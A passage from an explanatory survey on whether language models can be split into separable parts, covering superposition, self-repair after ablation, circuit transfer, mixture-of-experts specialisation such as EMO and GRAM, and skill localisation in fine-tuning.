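Copying a layer into another model copies everything that layer does, whether or not the task needs it. Similarly, removing a head or a neuron removes everything it does, even if the task needs some of it. These components rarely match the functions someone wants to separate, and they also depend on each other.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French". Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and that attention heads do too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

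As an invented example, suppose two neurons store three features like this:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results to get a score. On legal text, the score for "legal" is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the other two features each score −0.5, which the layer can treat as absent. Two neurons can therefore represent three features if the features rarely occur together. If a text is both French and legal, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the scores for "French" and "legal" both fall to 0.5.

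Switching off neuron 1 erases "French" and weakens the other two features to 0.75. Switching off neuron 2 leaves "French" intact but makes "legal" and "rhyme" indistinguishable, because both are now represented only by a value of −0.5 in neuron 1. There is no set of neurons we can switch off to remove "legal" and keep "rhyme".

One remedy is a sparse dictionary, a separate network that learns a long list of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. A perfect dictionary for this example would list the three rows, and someone could then subtract "legal" only when its score is positive. Real dictionaries lose a lot of the information in the activations. In a case Braun and colleagues cite, researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with a dictionary of 16 million entries, and the modified model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 would have with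 10% of its training. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one broad feature into many narrow ones, so the number of parts depends partly on the dictionary's size.

Splitting up the weights themselves avoids some of this. When Braun and colleagues allowed their method more pieces, it didn't use more. It used 9,972 pieces for their small model and rated only 205 of them necessary for an average token, though a whole task probably needs far more, since different tokens need different pieces. But when they ran only the pieces rated necessary at each token, the model was about as good as it had been after 8% to 12% of its training. The ratings were also fragile. A search for harmful settings of the "unnecessary" pieces did moderate damage after 20 steps, and after 160 steps the predictions no longer resembled the original model's.

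### Parts that every task uses

Some parts are hard to assign to a task because every task needs them. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons for this reason, only about 230 to 460 per model. A search for neurons that favour Chinese will miss them, although the model gets worse at Chinese without them.

Because tasks share components, a selection can also look like a separate subsystem when it isn't one. When Armstrong and colleagues removed the neurons that most favoured elementary science, performance fell in all four groups of school subjects. They suggest that the science questions rely on everyday vocabulary and common sense, which the other subjects also need.

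Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much circuits for different tasks overlap in Llama 3.1 8B. They found one circuit for addition, one for remembering which object is in which box, and one for a mixture of both tasks. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the box circuit. So about two thirds of the addition connections in the mixed circuit were also in the box circuit. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, on a scale where the whole model scores 1, so the shared connections are not enough to do that task without the specialised ones.

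The obvious solution is to keep the shared parts in every subsystem. A few hundred shared neurons add almost nothing to a subsystem's size, but a larger shared portion limits how small an adapted model can be. If tasks share 40% of a model and each needs another 5% of its own, a single-task model can't be smaller than 45% of the original, however precisely someone locates the 5%. This is partly why RoBERTa shrank by only a third in the skill-neuron experiment.

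### When later layers make up the loss

Removing a part can also change what the remaining parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the original answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

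After a layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, as layer 20 did in one example when layer 18 was ablated. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation would therefore make a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit seem to add only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variation in the compensation.

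This happened even though Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as

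$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to the right token's logit, and $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit itself. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

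Part of this compensation is a side effect of rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the other components' contributions end up slightly larger after the division. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

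A model's parts also resist clean separation because some neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

### Backups that single removals miss

When one part of a model is removed, other parts can compensate. This makes the removed part look less important than it is, and it can make its backup look irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying, and the logit of "Mary" is 2.57 higher than that of "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for them. Removing both groups at once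 does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately, added together.

Testing heads one at a time could miss both the main heads and their backups, so Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads turned off. They rank heads by how much their effect grows between the two measurements. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But researchers must already know which main heads to turn off, so the method can't replace the initial search.

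Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding the main parts of a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their effects. Mistakes are more likely for borderline components. This is reassuring if the goal is a rough map of the model, but less so if the goal is to delete a capability, since any missed backup component may preserve it.

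### Do backups really switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that compensate for a removed part were already active and working against it before the removal. If so, the name "backup" is misleading, because it suggests a part that waits until another fails.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each later component $r$ supported the right verdict. If a component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat until the signal became weak enough,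 and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.8. The component contributes −0.6 normally and 0.2 when the signal is gone. This increase of 0.8 looks as if the component is compensating for the missing signal, although it is following the same rule as before.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which pass the signal on. They had picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights. The other three did not, so some parts may still switch on.

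A component that counteracts others lowers the score of the right answer in the intact model, so removing it alone could look like an improvement. This might explain some of the cases where removing a head helps a task.

### Less compensation in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured compensation in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They used the same kind of task as Gong and colleagues, and removed enough name-copying heads to take away a similar direct contribution in each model. The table gives the results in logits.

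| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the removal, while the largest lost most of what the heads had contributed. With a smaller removal, worth 0.5, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss was about 0.38.

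One reason is that small models rely more on heads that suppress a name the model is already about to predict. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had much more suppression to release. Backup heads still mattered in the largest model, where loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from responding.

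If this holds more widely, then the larger the model, the more accurate a picture you get by removing parts one at a time, but the more harm each removal does. The evidence comes from one task with fixed sentence templates, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Scattered through the weights

Language-selective neurons separate well by function, as Armstrong and colleagues showed, but they are not stored next to each other. This matters for quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. A common method groups 128 neighbouring weights, records one range for the group, and stores each weight as one of 16 levels within that range.

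Armstrong and colleagues wanted to compress only the groups that contained no selective neurons and leave the others at full precision. In three models, they found no such group. This would be expected if selective neurons were scattered at random. In this test, 12% to 21% of neurons counted as selective, and even at 12%, the chance that a group of 128 contains none is 0.88¹²⁸, or about 1 in 13 million. The Llama model has only 1,792 groups of this size.

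The result depends on how many neurons need protecting. If only 1% were selective and they were scattered at random, about 28% of the groups would contain none. Protecting them could also prevent little damage, because compressing every group raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.08 nats and hurt no language much more than the others.

Reordering the neurons might solve the problem. A feed-forward block adds up its neurons' outputs, so their order makes no difference as long as each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move together. Someone could put all the selective neurons at one end and compress the rest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it.

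Switching off scattered neurons saves memory only if software then deletes them and stores smaller matrices. Even then, the saving may be slight, since the 2% of neurons whose removal ruined Mistral's Chinese hold only about 1.6% of its weights. Dropping whole layers instead isn't an option for every capability. The neurons for Spanish and Chinese were concentrated in the final layers, but those for English and code were spread throughout the model.

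Attention computations can also be spread across heads. In the small model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, most of the pieces that control where the model attends had weights in every head of their layer. Removing one head from such a layer would remove part of many computations and might not remove any completely.

### One task, several circuits

A set of components may also work only for the kind of prompt that researchers used to find it. Rai and colleagues tested this by writing 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each version, then checked whether it worked on other versions of the same task. The table counts pairs of versions across three models.

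| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing "Mary and John" sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When one version's circuit works on another version but not the reverse, it may contain everything the other version needs plus something extra, or the two versions may use partly different mechanisms.

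A varied discovery set may help. Rai and colleagues found one circuit using a mixture of addition and box problems. It was no larger than the single-task circuits, yet it scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. Mixing several formats of one task might also do little harm.

Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five small Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, even when the search was repeated with the same kind of tokens. But they worked on each other's tokens, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seems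 to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections. This fits the table above, where circuits for continuing a sequence always transferred. The differences between copying circuits are therefore less of a problem than the failed transfers on the boxes task.

Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's measured accuracy can change by up to 85 percentage points depending on how it is tested. Keeping only the selected connections gives the lower figures, and keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved gives the higher ones. Adapting a model by keeping whole heads also keeps all the connections between them, so the adapted model's accuracy may be closer to the higher figures.

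Sometimes the ability itself fails to transfer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums written in digits with the same sums in words. A model that did not use its digit circuit on a word problem almost always got the problem wrong, but models that did use it still sometimes failed. Checking for the circuit in a new format is therefore useful mainly as a warning of failure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) likewise links consistent circuits across subtasks to better generalisation.

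### Tasks with many steps

Most of these experiments score a single next token, but useful tasks often require a long series of decisions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied models that write out a logical argument step by step. The models' predictions were least certain at three points in each step: choosing a premise, deciding whether to choose another, and choosing a rule to apply.

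For each decision, the researchers found a set of about 3% of the attention heads that carried most of the information. They tested this by swapping the heads' outputs between two versions of a problem at the token just before the decision. In Llama 3.1 8B, 3% is about 31 heads. If the sets for the three decisions didn't overlap, they would contain about 92 heads, or 9% of the total. This count excludes the heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt, which were in earlier layers, where processing was spread more widely.

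The sets of heads transferred between different ways of writing out the argument, which is more encouraging than the results on boxes. Removing these heads also greatly reduced accuracy on two established tests of logical reasoning, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. But removing the selected heads also somewhat reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by an amount that varied between models. Without these heads, the models could still write arguments in the right format, but the logic was wrong. A subsystem that could do the whole task would need the heads for the decisions, the heads that read the problem, and whatever produces the format.

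## Can models be trained so that their parts work separately?

A developer who wants separable parts can use pretraining to encourage a model to develop them, instead of searching for them in a finished model. A mixture-of-experts design may not be enough, because a model that runs only a few experts for each token can still use nearly all of them over a whole task.

### What ordinary experts specialise in

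Wang and colleagues, who developed the model EMO, examined which tokens a standard mixture-of-experts model sends to which experts. They took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped those that the router sent to similar experts. The groups corresponded to prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be". Their post about EMO gives the example of a health article in which the main group was possessives and definite articles, which occur in English texts on any subject. The health article's tokens are therefore spread across many experts, and someone who wants only the medical part of the model has to keep most of the model.

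A related problem is that some experts don't specialize. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a small "standing committee" of experts in three models received most of the routing in every subject tested. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less active ones held knowledge of particular subjects.

Experts do specialize somewhat by subject, however. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held an unusually large share of the neurons important for only one kind of text. These experts made up 13% to 23% of the total, depending on the model, but held 66% to 83% of such neurons. On new text, their share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for others. They also processed text from other domains, so removing a whole expert usually removes more than one kind of knowledge.

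Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts work as separate modules by removing them from Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They used routing statistics to choose 16 experts for each of six domains before removing any. A group counted as a module if removing it did clearly more damage than removing 16 random experts, and if the worst damage to a related domain was at most a third of the damage to its own. Only the Arabic experts passed under the stricter statistical rule. Removing them raised the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic text and by 0.43 on English, the next most affected language. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 on general questions, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

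They seem to have removed the experts with the same 16 numbers from every layer, although expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next. Choosing experts separately for each layer might have revealed cleaner modules.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, did choose experts layer by layer, with much better results. They used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. For each domain, they ran the model on 25 problems together with its own answers. They scored each expert by its router weight times the length of its output vector, giving more importance to tokens whose vectors changed most in that layer. With the top half of its experts, the model averaged 66.6% on eight tests, compared with 67.2% for the whole model.

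When the model kept only a quarter of its experts, its average score fell to 45.2%, and its score on medical exam questions fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design, lost only about five points on average with the same fraction of experts. A very large standard mixture can therefore lose many experts and still do well in one domain, but the number it can lose depends on the model and the task.

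### One pool of experts for each document

EMO's training method relies on the fact that the words in a document usually concern the same subject. In a standard mixture, the router gives each expert $i$ a probability $p_{t,i}$ at token $t$, and the layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. Its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}_t} p_{t,i}\,E_i(x_t) + E_s(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's vector, $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of chosen experts, and $E_s$ is a shared expert that is always on. During training, EMO first averages the probabilities over all $T$ tokens in the document and puts the top $d$ experts in a pool $\mathcal{D}$:

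$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero. For the experts in the pool, it divides each probability by the pool's total at that token, $q_t$, so that they add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}}{q_t}, \qquad q_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_{t,j}$$

Each token then gets the $k$ experts with the highest values of $\hat{p}$, which are all in the pool. The output formula is the same except that $\hat{p}$ replaces $p$.

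In an invented example, a layer has five experts and runs two of them at each token. The document is "The fever fell", and the pool size is three.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Standard choice | Choice from pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| fever | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
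| fell | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | | |

The standard router uses all five experts across three words. EMO's pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 3, which have the highest averages. At "The", these three have a total probability of 0.50, so the new probabilities for experts 1 and 2 are 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 and 0.12/0.50 = 0.24. Expert 4 may be the best one for "the" in general, but the router cannot select it here because it is outside the pool. Gradient descent therefore has to train the pool's experts to handle the grammar of medical texts as well as their medical content.

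Different documents get different pools. Nobody labels the documents by subject, and the router makes the choice.

### Balancing the load and varying the pool

Without a correction, a router may send almost everything to a few experts, and the others learn nothing. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the fraction of the routing that goes to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average probability. The penalty favours an even spread across experts.

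This conflicts with EMO's pools if the training program computes the penalty on only a few documents at a time, as many programs do. Suppose there are four experts, and a medical document uses the first two equally and a legal document uses the other two equally. The penalty for either document alone is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Training could lower it to 1 by spreading each document over all four experts, which would destroy the separation. If the program computes the penalty on both documents together, every expert has a share of 0.25, and the penalty is already 1. Wang and colleagues therefore combined routing statistics from many documents across their processors. Training was unstable when they balanced the load locally.

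A small pool forces more separation but leaves the model fewer experts to use. Fixing the pool size in training also makes the model work best with exactly that number of experts. In a trial with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on the knowledge test MMLU when it could use 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% when it could use all of them. The researchers then drew a random pool size for each document, from the number of experts that run at each token up to the full number. The scores rose to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

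### How much can EMO lose?

The main version of EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active at each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including the shared one. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard mixture of the same design on the same data. The table gives scores in percent with all experts available.

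| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored lower than the standard model on four of the five rows, though the researchers say it matches that model. The gaps are small, so separation seems to have done little harm to performance. Both models are also weak. Each solved fewer than one in seven of the GSM8K problems, so that test is a poor guide to how much separation would harm a model that is good at mathematics.

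The researchers then picked experts for each domain, such as physics or law, and deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 point on average, while the standard mixture lost about 10. With 12.5% kept, the average losses were about 3 and 15 points. The next table gives EMO's scores.

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
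| 128 (100%) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 27.8 |
| 64 (50%) | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 27.1 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 27.5 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 23.3 |

Accounting for guessing makes the losses look somewhat larger. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The full EMO model scores 17.8 points above that, and keeping 16 experts per layer preserves 14.9 of those points, or 84%. But a standard mixture that lost 15 points on MMLU would score only about two points above guessing.

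This is also evidence that a small part of a generative model can write coherent text. In one GSM8K problem, Harry slept 9 hours and James slept two thirds as long, and the task is to find the difference. With 8 experts per layer, the standard mixture-of-experts model wrote "2005" repeatedly, while EMO correctly calculated 9 − 6 = 3. EMO had been trained to work with only some of its parts, unlike the BERT models for which researchers trained masks over individual weights.

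Keeping 16 experts leaves roughly 2 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take about 4 gigabytes, compared with 28 for the full model. The reduced model still runs the same number of experts for each token, so it saves memory but little computation.

The method works less well when a task has no clear subject. MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have a category called "other" for questions that don't fit elsewhere. On those questions, subsets from a less-trained version of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages, arguing that it doesn't test selection for a specific domain. That is reasonable, but a general assistant receives many such questions.

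### Choosing experts from one prompt

To choose experts for a task, the researchers run a few prompts, average the router's probabilities over the tokens in each layer, and keep the experts with the highest averages. This needs no gradients or ablation. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a single prompt worked about as well as a full validation set, although each prompt contained five solved examples besides the question. GSM8K prompts contained eight. Accuracy was lower when the prompts had no solved examples, but five prompts were still enough to choose a useful subset.

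On GSM8K, using fewer prompts even gave better results. The researchers suggest that averaging over many examples may blur the choice.

In ordinary models, strong activation is weak evidence that a task needs a component. Router probabilities are a better guide in EMO because training used the same rule to choose a pool of experts for each document. Selecting experts for a task applies that rule to the task's prompts instead. The more elaborate scoring method of Dong and colleagues gave EMO similar results. In the standard mixture, it helped when many experts remained, but performance still fell sharply with small subsets. The choice of experts does matter in EMO, which soon fell to guessing when they were picked at random.

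### Deciding the domains in advance

A more direct way to get a mathematics expert is to train one on mathematics. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva et al., 2024) trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. It then combined the feed-forward blocks of these copies and the original into one mixture, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the result on 80 billion more tokens so that the router could learn to use the experts. The average score rose from 40.7% for the original Llama to 47.9%. A mixture that started from four identical copies and was trained on the same data scored 46.3%, so most of the gain came from the data and the larger model.

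The last stage of training weakened the link between each expert and its domain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the router sent more tokens to the code expert and the original Llama than to the mathematics expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that specialisation only partly survived. Someone who kept only the mathematics expert for such problems might therefore be keeping the wrong one.

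*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this joint training. It is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation receives a public model with 7 billion parameters, adds a copy of the model's feed-forward blocks as a new expert, and trains only that expert and its part of the router. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so every new expert learns to work with the same public expert. In a test with four experts, this raised the average score to 46.7%, compared with 38.8% when the experts were trained without the frozen public expert.

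The full version, with eight experts and 37 billion parameters, averaged 52.4% on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4% for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. Because an organisation's data shapes only its own expert and router entry, deleting those removes the data's direct influence on the model. EMO does not guarantee this, since documents on the same subject can use different pools and all documents train the shared parts.

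Fixed domains also have disadvantages. Someone has to sort the training data, and a task such as tax law may not belong to any of the chosen domains. In Shi and colleagues' four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8% after some extra training of its router. An ordinary mixture scored 51.5% when trained on all the data with twice as much computation as FlexOlmo, and 46.3% when trained on half the data with the same computation.

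### An earlier attempt without labels

*ModuleFormer*, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), had already tried to produce modules without domain labels. It adds a training objective that increases the mutual information between tokens and experts:

$$I = H(m) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} H(m \mid x)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly a choice is spread, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of tokens in a batch. The first term is high when the experts $m$ share the work equally over the batch. The second is low when the router strongly prefers a few experts for each token. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version on Python code, with an extra penalty that concentrated the work in fewer experts. They could then remove 40% to 50% of its parameters without making it worse at programming.

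Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found it no better than a standard mixture. Its performance dropped considerably when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts. The training objective may explain this, because a model that sent all prepositions to one expert and all commas to another would have high mutual information between tokens and experts, but every document would still need both experts. EMO's pools require neighbouring tokens to use the same experts, which ModuleFormer's objective does not.

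### Modules that can be taken out

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off EMO's experts for risky domains, but they measured only the abilities they wanted to keep and did not check whether any others were gone.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces GRAM, a method for training a model so that its parts work separately. Each layer has one large core block, plus a small module for each restricted domain, such as virology. On virology text, both the core and the virology module run. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, so more specialised knowledge ends up in the module. On ordinary text, training updates the core, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it. Developers can later delete the virology module for most users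 and keep it for approved laboratories.

In an experiment with children's stories, deleting a topic's module from GRAM left it about as good at predicting stories on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. For comparison, a model that never saw stories on the topic was about as good as an ordinary model 65% of the way through. Both figures are well above zero because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from stories on other topics.

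Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to separate models trained on filtered data. It also resisted fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens of the removed subject about as well as those models did, though a determined attacker could use far more text. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to the models trained on filtered data, and removing a module did more damage in larger models.

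GRAM needs labels for the restricted text, but one training run can produce every combination of modules. It is closer than EMO to the safety version of the original proposal, although it does not locate the dangerous part of an existing model.

### Separation without interpretation

These designs prepare a model for selection during pretraining, whereas researchers had hoped to understand a finished model well enough to identify its useful parts. With EMO, a user can pick a subset of experts without knowing what any of them computes, because pretraining has already made the router's outputs a usable guide. An AI system later labeled groups of EMO's tokens with descriptions such as "health" and "US politics", but selection doesn't use these labels.

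Selection can then replace fine-tuning for fitting the model to a smaller device, but it adds no skill. On GSM8K, the best subset scored 12.2% and the whole model scored 12.0%, whereas fine-tuning the whole model raised its score to 27.8%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a subset with 32 experts per layer and put it back into the full model. This improved the full model, although the subset did better alone.

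The main drawback is that someone has to pretrain the model this way, and the largest of these purpose-built models, FlexOlmo, is about one eighteenth the size of DeepSeek-R1. But it may be possible to add separation late in training. Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture on 1 trillion tokens, then introduced document pools for a final 50 billion. With 32 experts per layer, the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU, 3.5 points below the full model's 42.3%. EMO lost 1.4 points at that size, and the ordinary mixture lost about 10. Fifty billion tokens is far more than most users could afford to train on, but a developer already running such a final phase could add the pools to it.

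## How does choosing parts compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

Choosing experts in EMO did not make the model better at mathematics, but fine-tuning did. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning can show what the training adds and whether choosing parts could have done the same.

### A few thousand changed weights

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but most of the changes may not matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 classification tasks and then built grafted models, which take a few weights from the fine-tuned model and all the others from the pretrained one:

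$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a mask with an entry for every weight. If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.53 during fine-tuning, the graft uses 0.53 if the weight's mask entry is one and 0.50 if it is zero. To find the mask, the researchers started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection with 100 steps of gradient descent.

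With the larger of two training sets, a graft of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. That percentage slightly overstates the result because guessing already earns part of the score. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft kept about 91% of the accuracy above chance. GPT-2 needed more weights, about 0.05% of its total.

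If changing one weight in ten thousand is enough, the pretrained model must already do nearly everything the task requires. This supports choosing parts instead of fine-tuning. However, the method needs a fine-tuned model to supply both the positions of the weights and their new values. When the researchers reset the chosen weights and trained only those, the results were about as good, so the positions are useful even without the values. Finding the positions directly from the pretrained model remained an open problem.

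The grafted weights also don't work without the other pretrained weights. When the researchers set those other weights to zero, the model failed even if it kept 90% of its weights. Small grafts depended on the training procedure too. Fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a common optimiser, produced a small working graft only when a penalty discouraged large total changes to the weights.

### Strengthened, extended or hidden

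Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how fine-tuning affects one circuit in Llama-7B. They told the model which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what was in one of them. The original model answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although that training included no questions about boxes.

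The researchers found 72 attention heads in the original model that scored 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average and left the feed-forward blocks intact. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models, almost nine tenths of each full model's accuracy. Random sets of heads scored close to zero. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism.

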